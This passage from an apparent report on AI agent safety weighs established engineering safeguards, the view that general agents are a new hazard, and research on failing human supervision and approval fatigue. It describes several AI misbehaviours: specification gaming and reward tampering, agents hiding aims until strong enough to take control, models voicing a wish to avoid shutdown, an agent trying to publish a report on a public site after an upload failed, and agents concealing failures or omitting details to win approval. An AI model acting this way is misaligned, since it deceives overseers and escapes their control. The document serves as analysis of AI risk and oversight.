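Khlaaf's approach puts the burden of proof on the developer before use. Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful that AI risks can be judged in advance, and prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They also argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis because there are no comparable past events to count. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a failure rate for one shutdown system is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor approve of aviation regulators who held AI to existing standards. But Khlaaf's approach could mean keeping a general agent with no fixed task out of a hospital or a weapons system until someone finds a way to measure its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach leaves more room to deploy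 the agent with safeguards and learn from what happens.

Critics from the other direction think both camps give alignment too small a role. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls for faster work on alignment as well as on safeguards, because future systems will be able to cause more severe incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose alignment, which they say has made models' outputs less harmful and helped companies sell the models. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision, and this comparison also suggests a reason to fund research into the risk.

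### Evidence that would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". A more capable model would not by itself prove them wrong, because their argument is about what happens between a model and its effects. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. Agents with those abilities would be much stronger evidence against their claims about limits outside the model.

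They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters more for safety because if an agent could talk almost anyone into approving a payment, human approval would no longer be an independent check on it.

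Rapid adoption would be another bad sign. In 2025 they had seen no examples of organisations rushing AI into highly consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and they called the speed of adoption a key measure to watch.

Their *continuity hypothesis* holds that dangerous behaviour will become visible while the harm is still small. They cite the 2026 incidents as evidence, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces, did relatively little damage and provoked a fierce public reaction. The hypothesis would be in doubt if the first sign of some new behaviour were a disaster, or if agents concealed their actions for a long time. Early signs also help only if people act on them, and at OpenAI the tests continued despite several alerts.

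Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that OpenAI had not properly applied known safeguards before the Hugging Face breach. If they are right, the breach does not show that those safeguards are inadequate. A similar breach at a laboratory that had isolated its agents, restricted their credentials and acted on the first alert would be much stronger evidence against their view.

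## The view that general agents are a new kind of hazard

Some researchers expect established safeguards to become less effective, even when companies apply them properly, because agents keep becoming more capable. The more moderate of them want new rules and controls for agents now. Others think people could permanently lose control of AI.

### Four marks of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, made an early version of the case, when few general agents were in use. They don't sort systems into agents and non-agents. Instead they list four characteristics, and the more of these a system has, the more agency it has:

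- *Underspecification* is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

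Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the user no longer chooses which papers matter. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. Chan and colleagues say these robots are autonomous but lack agency.

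Some of the older systems do quite well on this list, as a comparison with a refinery's predictive controller shows.

| Mark | Invoice script | Refinery controller | General agent paying invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | None, since a programmer wrote every step | Some, since engineers write the cost function and the controller works out the adjustments | High, since the manager says only "pay what's due" |
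| Directness of impact | High | High | High, unless a person approves payments |
| Goal-directedness | Low | High, since it minimises one number | Fairly high, though the goal is in words |
| Long-term planning | None | Some, up to its prediction horizon | Potentially hours of linked steps |

The refinery controller, a decades-old design, has all four marks to some degree. Chan and colleagues themselves mention Google's cooling systems, Amazon's supply chain software and the recommendation systems at YouTube and Spotify as steps towards greater agency. The four marks therefore describe a gradual rise in agency and don't on their own show a break with the past.

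The refinery controller lacks breadth. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) account for breadth in their own three "pillars" of agency: goal-directedness, intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it) and affordances (the actions open to a system). They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control scenarios. A self-driving car pursues a goal and acts directly on the world, but it knows about little except driving. On this account, the good safety record of much narrow automation is to be expected and offers little reassurance about general agents.

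Khlaaf objects that talk of autonomy excuses companies from responsibility. Chan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that a company can be responsible for its agent, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring. They use the word "agency" to challenge the assumption that developers fully control what their systems do.

### Different in kind or only in scale

The idea of a software agent is decades old. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), what is new is that a language model supplies the reasoning and tools supply the "hands". Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the resulting difference from conventional software is "not merely one of scale". They accept that the aim of control is still to get useful work from a system while keeping the harm from violations acceptable, but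 they think the usual mechanisms cannot express the rules that agents require.

Their main example is an agent that may read a customer database and may also send email. Either action is harmless alone, but an agent that reads the database and then emails someone outside the company may have leaked customer data. An ordinary permission check considers one action at a time, so it allows both. Kaptein and colleagues would add software outside the agent that estimates the probability *p* that the next action breaks a rule:

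$$p=f(\text{agent},\ \text{steps so far},\ \text{proposed action},\ \text{state of the organisation})$$

An outgoing email might get a *p* of 0.01 at the start of a task and 0.6 after the agent has opened the customer database. The company decides at what value to block the email or ask a person. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments with this proposal.

Some checks already depended on history in the 1990s, when HNC's fraud software compared each card payment with the cardholder's past spending. But card payments resemble one another, so a bank can learn what a normal history looks like. An agent's history might include a web search, a spreadsheet and a message from another agent, in an order that has never occurred before. Agents therefore pose a substantially new problem for simple permissions, although fraud detection is a starting point for designing a replacement.

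Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list similar differences from conventional machine learning in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. They add that agents meet situations their designers did not anticipate, and they define an agentic system partly as one that acts far more often than people check it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that agents are a new hazard has three premises and a conclusion:

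1. A general agent finds methods that its designers did not foresee.
2. Its abilities grow with each new model, while its permissions stay the same.
3. The safeguards around it are themselves software, and some of them are within its reach.
4. Limits that held for narrow systems therefore weaken as ability rises.

### Unforeseen methods

Companies want agents partly because of the first premise. Chan and colleagues point out that a system free to choose its own route can search more solutions, and may find a better one than a person would have. They cite AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that seemed confusing at the time. A company that prevents its agents from doing anything unexpected also loses this benefit.

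AlphaGo was a narrow system, so a weaker form of the premise was true before general agents existed. Google's cooling software likewise found practices that were new to its operators.

General agents differ from older systems in what a surprise can affect, not in the number of options they have. AlphaGo's designers couldn't predict its strategy, but they knew that every move would be a stone on a board. A general agent's unexpected action might be an email to a customer or a change to a supplier's record. Kaptein and colleagues stress how many paths an agent could take, and an agent that picks one of 12 tools at each of ten steps does have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible sequences. But two Go players can place their first ten stones in more than 10²⁵ ways.

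### New abilities under old permissions

A company could switch its invoice agent to a newer model without changing the agent's logins or permissions. Those permissions determine what other software will allow the agent to do, but what it can achieve with them also depends on its skill. Bengio and colleagues warn that limiting an AI system to internet access may sound strict, but skilled hackers need little more, and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

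Greater skill can also produce worse results. Bengio and colleagues appeal to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose a company scores its agent on how many invoices it closes in a day, and three methods exist:

| Method | Invoices closed | Closed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Check every invoice separately | 40 | 40 |
| Check invoices in batches by supplier | 60 | 58 |
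| Close disputed invoices without resolving them | 200 | 20 |

An agent that can find only the first two methods will choose batches, and the company will be satisfied with the result. A more capable agent, with the same scoring rule and permissions, finds the third, and the number of correctly closed invoices falls from 58 to 20. This is specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated measure in a way its designers did not want. Chan and colleagues cite research in which larger models or longer training led to abrupt increases in such gaming.

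Older systems also changed after installation, as FICO's self-adjusting fraud model did. But that model still produced only a score, and getting better at spotting stolen cards did not make it better at anything else. A new language model may improve at programming, planning and persuasion at once. Some abilities also appear without anyone trying to build them, as arithmetic did in earlier language models. The narrow systems in refineries, banks and data centres offer no real precedent for this.

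### Safeguards within reach

Bengio and colleagues base their version of the third premise on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that rewards come from outside the agent's environment, so the agent can get more reward only by doing what the reward measures. This assumption fails for a general agent, because the computer that stores the reward is part of the world the agent can affect. Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish. The training works until the bear is strong enough to take the fish. They compare some current safety methods to building a cage around the cub when nobody has ever seen an adult bear.

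They also draw on a mathematical result that, under certain assumptions, the policy with the highest long-run reward is to take control of the reward mechanism. But a theorem about the best possible policy doesn't show which policy training will produce, as another of their examples illustrates. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but that goal was a place in the game, not the reward itself. The experiment is good evidence that training can instil unintended goals, but much weaker evidence that capable agents will try to seize their own rewards.

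The third premise requires only that agents be good enough with software to interfere with the software around them, whether or not that prediction holds. Narrow automation offers almost no precedent for this. A refinery's optimiser, for example, had no connection to the trip limits and no ability to look for one. The closest precedents are human, such as employees who falsify records.

Engineers still decide much of what an agent can reach, so the third premise is true of many current installations but need not be true of agents in general.

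### Which limits weaken

If the three premises hold, a test of a safeguard such as a sandbox can go out of date because the sandbox may later have to contain a more capable model. Tests of a relief valve don't have this problem, because the valve faces the same kind of steam from one test to the next. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where the accepted probability of a catastrophic failure is below one in a billion per flight hour. They think developers are far from being able to measure AI risks that precisely.

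The conclusion is too broad, though, because some safeguards depend more than others on the agent's lack of skill. Kaptein and colleagues note that an instruction in a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot prevent it. Checks inside the agent's own code are stronger, but an agent that can write code might get around them. Removing a permission, the kind of safeguard that supporters of established engineering prefer, blocks a whole category of action however capable the model is, as long as the agent has no other route to the same result. Rising ability is therefore a serious problem for prompt instructions and internal checks, but matters less when the permission has been removed.

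### New governance now

Moderate proponents of this view want controls designed for agents but don't predict a catastrophe. A workshop report from CSET concludes that agents may worsen existing problems with AI and create new ones, including disputes about who is responsible when an agent causes harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal analysis from July 2026, argues that people struggle to identify and control risks when they can't foresee an agent's actions. Correcting the agent afterwards is also hard if it can't reliably explain what it did.

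*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues more bluntly that open agent systems "cannot be secured by simply extending conventional software controls". Conventional security tries to remove weaknesses before release and treats a successful attack as an exception, whereas an agent has to remain safe while misuse and partial break-ins continue during normal operation. Yet two of the paper's proposed remedies are to give the agent only the authority its task needs and to let people interrupt it, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor would accept. The practical measures in the moderate version of this view are often closer to established engineering than its language suggests.

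Rules for agents are still scarce. Singapore released a framework in January 2026, and in July *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) described it as the only one dedicated to agents. The OCC's framework for American bank examiners followed in November. In 2023, Chan and colleagues had suggested a stricter approach, which would bar systems above a threshold of agency from fields such as energy, finance and health care. A regulator would first need a way to measure the four marks, and Chan and colleagues called for research on this.

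### Loss of control

The strong version of this view is that people could lose control of AI altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It finds that experts disagree about how likely this is.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable agent may come to pursue both as a means to its other goals. If people would object and the agent is still weaker than they are, they argue, its best plan is to hide these aims and behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

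Besides the three premises above, this requires the agent to have lasting goals that conflict with what people want and to plan well enough to hide them. The early evidence was suggestive at most. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which further training made a language model more likely to express a wish to avoid shutdown, but they caution that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know the probability of a disaster. They invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for caution before anyone runs an experiment that could cause an extremely severe disaster, even when the likelihood is unknown. They cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10%. These estimates are opinions, but they show that the concern is not confined to a fringe.

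Their alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability that a statement is true and would have no goals of its own. It could also check an agent's proposed actions and block those too likely to cause harm. They admit that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Essentially the same loop already turns language models into agents, so the proposal would still need controls on how people use it.

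### Replies to "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the writer Scott Alexander. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. Much of the disagreement follows from that forecast, but some of Alexander's arguments don't depend on it.

One disagreement concerns the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor studied cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, and Alexander replies that the least cautious users set the pace. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. This is only partial evidence about agents, because a doctor who asks for advice still makes the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a closer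 example. It reports that agents built with OpenClaw, the open-source program, became popular in 2026 and were involved in several security and alignment problems.

Alexander agrees that control without alignment is valuable while AI is near human level. Beyond that level, he thinks the comparison with ordinary computer security no longer holds. An email provider knows that its spam filter is not plotting against it, but he thinks a highly capable AI system would be more like the staff of an intelligence agency, which has to check its employees' loyalty as well as maintain its computer security. The analogy is a good argument for working on alignment, but it gives no reason to neglect control, since intelligence agencies also limit what each employee can see.

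He also rejects the idea that some risks are too speculative to be a priority. He recalls that in early March 2020 some observers played down the new coronavirus because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. He concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The coronavirus example shows that uncertainty is a poor reason to assume safety, but not how much to spend on any particular risk.

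Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), is sympathetic to the thesis but objects to the word "normal" because it suggests that AI fails in ways people already understand. For about a day in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. A faulty hidden instruction was a plausible explanation, but some of the evidence for it came from Grok's own account, which it might have invented. Programmers of Zuckerman's generation assumed that they had made the mistakes in a program and could trace them. Much established engineering relies on that assumption, so his objection is about more than vocabulary.

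In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander accepts that OpenAI may have botched its test environment but still considers the Hugging Face breach a clear case of misalignment.

### What would count against this view

To test the claim that limits weaken as ability rises, researchers could give successive models the same tasks, permissions and safeguards, and count how often each gets past a limit. If the count stayed flat or fell over several generations, that would be evidence against the claim. If this happened only with well-isolated agents, it would support the narrower claim that weak safeguards fail first.

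The strong version is harder to refute by watching what agents do, because it predicts that a capable agent with conflicting goals would behave well until it no longer had to. Evidence from inside the models would be stronger, for example if reliable methods for reading a model's internal states repeatedly found no hidden goals as models became more capable.

Alexander concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI remained weak and "unagentic". A long plateau in ability would weaken his case, but the steep rise in OSWorld scores since 2024 suggests that no such plateau has begun. Agents could also become narrower in use even as models improve. Companies might decide that an agent with six tools and a fixed task is more profitable than one that can do anything, much as earlier plans for autonomous software ended in products with limited jobs.

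Records of actual harm would also help test this view. If it is right, systems with more of the four marks should cause more serious accidents than less agentic systems doing similar work with the same permissions.

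## The view that human supervision was already failing

Supporters of established engineering and people who see agents as a new hazard both want a person to approve risky actions or step in when something goes wrong. A third group of researchers thinks this safeguard was already weak before agents existed, because people are poor at watching machines that almost always work, and while they watch they lose the skills they would need to take over. In their view, the problem is decades old and unsolved, and general agents spread it from control rooms and cockpits, where trained staff struggled with it, to ordinary work.

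### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic version of the argument comes from a psychologist at University College London. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where automatic systems handled normal running and an operator had to take over when something went wrong. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, often because they think the operator is unreliable. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the faults nobody foresaw.
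2. Physical skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice.
3. Knowledge fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens.
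4. A sense of the plant's current state takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over in seconds has to decide with very little information.
5. The takeover comes when the process is already misbehaving, so it demands more skill than usual from a person who now has less.

Bainbridge thought that watching for faults, like taking over from the automation, was more than people could do. Experiments from around 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

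When a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator who supervises it has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can't check the computer's decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is a doubtful standard for reviewing them.

She recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically where stopping costs little. Operators should run the process by hand for part of each shift, or at least practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If people must check a computer's decisions, it should make them by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems,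 which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

She also suspected that the plants of her day relied on skills their supervisors had learned by running them by hand. The next generation of supervisors would not have that experience.

### Experiments, accidents and lost skill

Bainbridge's short paper based its argument on other people's studies. Later experiments tested parts of it directly. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems*, gave thirty students a simulation in which coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for clearing boxes and lost points for those that reached the centre. There were always too many to clear, so either the student or the computer had to choose which to target. They divided the work between student and computer in ten ways, from fully manual to fully automatic.

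Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed the student full control three times, at random moments, for a minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was going on. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that this arrangement helped only while the automation worked. Having the computer carry out the actions made people worse at recovering when it failed.

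An earlier experiment with an expert system for navigation had suggested the cause. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do after the system failed, most likely because they had gone from acting to watching. Later researchers called the general pattern the lumberjack effect ("the higher they are, the further they fall"), a phrase that *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* traces to a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. The box-clearing trials lasted forty minutes in all, so they provide good evidence about lost awareness but little about skills that fade over years.

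Psychologists distinguish two habits that make supervision worse. *Complacency* is checking too little because the machine is usually right. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link poor monitoring to people's tendency to drift into unrelated thoughts.

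Several aircraft accidents fit the argument closely. Kaber and Endsley describe one in which the autopilot on a Boeing 747 compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the problem. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control. In Detroit in 1987, an airliner's crew relied on a system to warn them if the wing flaps were set wrongly. The system failed, the crew didn't check the flaps themselves, and only one person on board survived.

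*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as another case in which operators could not retake control. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered from it. Such cases show how this failure happens, but not whether automation has made flying more dangerous overall, because nobody investigates the flights on which an autopilot prevented a tired pilot's mistake.

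Evidence of lost skill has begun to appear in medicine. In 2025 researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights suspicious growths. In the later colonoscopies, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients. Other things may also have changed at the clinics, so the drop suggests a loss of skill but doesn't measure how quickly skill decays. The study is still closer to the situation Bainbridge worried about than the laboratory games are, because it followed experienced doctors doing their real work.

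### The user as supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them few practical ways to do so, and using the agent weakens the skills that checking requires.

A refinery operator's job is to supervise, whereas an agent's user has to supervise while trying to get something else done. The material to check includes the model's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and the messages its components exchange. It arrives faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct once it had passed its tests.

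Agents also break Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously, because they try another method when something goes wrong. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside Anthropic in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Other software blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, the user might have seen only a finished task.

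Lawmakers also rely on human supervision. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider this approach ill-suited to systems that companies intend to run largely without people. Many agents may not count as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, a duty to stay alert will achieve little by itself.

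### Approval fatigue

The best figures on how people supervise agents come from coding. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 they were accepting 97%. About 62% of users had also reduced the number of requests they saw, either by switching off permission checks at some point or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

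A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5% of requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they object when the question seems worth their time.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier, a second model that checks each proposed action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that testers had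 approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone guarding a company's live database would probably do better. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the setting, because all the testers shared it and the later ones had simply clicked through more requests.

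The company's figures from real use are less persuasive. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users choose their own mode, and may choose differently for different work, and another model graded the harm.

Many agents now run with nobody watching. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes finished by morning. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones. It regards these figures as upper bounds because its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People seem to be least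 involved where the work is hardest to check, although only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible.

### One harmful request in 200

Suppose an office worker sees 200 requests a day from an agent, and one of them is harmful. At Anthropic's early-session rate of 17%, the worker will stop the harmful request about one day in six. At the later rate of 5%, it will be one day in twenty. If the worker manages 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the other 150, and the harmful one is equally likely to come at any point, the chance of stopping it is

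$$\frac{50}{200}\times 0.17+\frac{150}{200}\times 0.05=0.08$$

Over 20 working days, the worker would approve 3,980 harmless requests and about 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Reading more carefully would help, but at 30 seconds per request it would take an hour and 40 minutes a day, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests.

A classifier that caught 89% would miss about two of the 20. In an earlier test on its own employees' work, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a rate that here would mean less than one wrongly blocked action a day. A person who looked only at blocked requests would see fewer than two a day and could spend several minutes on each.

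The drawback is that the person would never see the harmful requests that the classifier let through. The 89% figure also may not hold for other work. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the earlier version missed 17%. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, so asking them about their intent uses their attention better than asking them about commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

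### When approvals become training data

Poor supervision may also affect the agents. Developers train language models partly on human feedback and often judge agents by whether users accept their work. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired users quickly approve summaries that are fluent and confident. The developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the next model on them. That model writes smoother summaries with fewer awkward details, and users scrutinise them even less.

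Suppose an agent can describe a batch of payments in two ways. One version mentions that a supplier's bank details have changed, and users approve it 90% of the time because some of them stop to investigate. The other omits the change, and users approve it 98% of the time. Training that rewards approval will favour the second version, although nobody intended to hide the change. This is specification gaming, and it is possible here because approval depends on what the reviewer notices.

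Each step in the loop has some evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal a failure by inventing a file or substituting a different source. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating in a deployed agent, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential one. A developer could break the loop by scoring approvals against later results, such as whether the supplier was paid.

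### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. They also cite users' own reports of flagging attention and a study that found weaker connectivity in the brains of people writing essays with a language model. That study is weak evidence about supervising agents, since writing an essay is a different task.

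There is some evidence that people adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, interrupt it more often. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which shows that users were steering the work, not necessarily catching dangerous steps. People can learn where to direct their attention, but there is much less evidence that they can learn to stay attentive through two hundred requests.

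A stronger objection is that better tools will suffice. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this and propose several tools. For example, an agent might have to finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, or a user might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. But they reply that explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no screen design can cure exhaustion. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and separate the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits from an approval.

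Anthropic's test favours the tools for catching individual dangerous commands. A classifier doesn't get bored, and its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But it mostly replaces the reviewer, which leaves open Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, as one answer, planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person finds them. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors could have the same effect unless users know about the practice, and managers might use the results to rate employees. Users also tend to dislike tools that make them think harder, so a company that sells such tools may lose customers to one that doesn't.

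Others think alignment will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated this, that no agent can suit everyone because people's needs conflict, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could reward the wrong behaviour. They are right about the present, but they underestimate what partial success would achieve. If better training made harmful requests a hundred times rarer in the example above, the worker would see one every 100 working days and would almost certainly approve it. That is still far better than the 92 or so that the same worker would now approve in that time. Improving the agent can reduce harm even while the supervisor gets worse, provided the remaining failures are not the most serious ones.

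### What agents add

The number of steps AI agents take is the least novel part of the supervision problem. In the 1990s there were already too many card payments for a person to approve each one, and Bainbridge had concluded even earlier that people cannot check a faster decision-maker in real time.

A bigger change is that supervisors may have no training in the work they oversee. Pilots and refinery operators have formal training and usually some experience of manual control. An agent's user may ask for a program in a language they can't read, or a contract they couldn't have drafted. Bainbridge worried about a second generation of operators who had never run the plant by hand, and many users of agents have likewise never done the work themselves. Others may gradually lose practice, since Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Employers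 can, however, choose who reviews an agent's work.

An agent's steps are so varied that the old remedies fail, which is a substantive change for supervision that depends on rehearsal. Practice by hand, simulators and well-placed alarms all assume a particular process that people can learn. An agent may pay a supplier, alter a database and answer a customer's complaint in one day, and no simulator covers that. Bainbridge admitted that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault and suggested teaching general strategies for dealing with one, but her operators at least knew their plant. Variety also explains much of the lack of training, because no one could be an expert in everything a general agent might do.

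An organisation can partly fix this problem by dividing the agent's requests among people who know the work. An accounts clerk who sees only changes to suppliers' bank details, perhaps three a week, can learn what a suspicious one looks like and has time to phone the supplier. The same clerk would be of little use approving every command the agent runs.

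## Whether an agent can be approved before it is used

An accounts clerk checks an agent's payments after the company has started using the agent. Many older safeguards apply earlier. Someone lists what a system will be used for and what it can do, tests it, and approves it before anyone relies on it. Functional-safety standards and bank model-risk rules both work roughly this way. Supporters of established engineering think general agents can be approved in a similar way. People who see agents as a new kind of hazard doubt this, because they think nobody can list all of a general agent's uses and capabilities.

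### Counting the sequences

A common argument for the second view is arithmetic. Suppose an agent can take any of 50 actions at each of 20 steps. The number of possible sequences is

$$50^{20}\approx 9.5\times 10^{33},$$

or about 10³⁴. A tester who tried a million sequences a second would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years to get through them.

The number of possible sequences proves little by itself about whether an agent can be approved before it is used. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Programmers trust it after testing some ordinary pairs and the awkward ones, such as those whose sum is too large to store, because addition works the same way for nearly every pair. Many of an agent's sequences are also equivalent in practice. For example, reading three emails in a different order usually doesn't change whom the company pays.

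*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes established methods that use this kind of structure. Property-based testing checks a rule that should hold in every run, such as never paying the same invoice twice. Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that should have a known effect. If a tester shuffles the invoices in a folder, the total paid should stay the same.

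Sampling also works without a complete list of possible sequences. If a system fails on a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* randomly chosen tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 3,000 tasks without a failure are good evidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand tasks, whether it has ten possible sequences or 10³⁴.

### What the sample has to represent

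The sampling calculation is valid only if the test tasks come from the same mix as the real ones, which engineers call the operational profile. The makers of early fraud-detection networks could test them on card payments held back from training, because next month's payments would look much the same.

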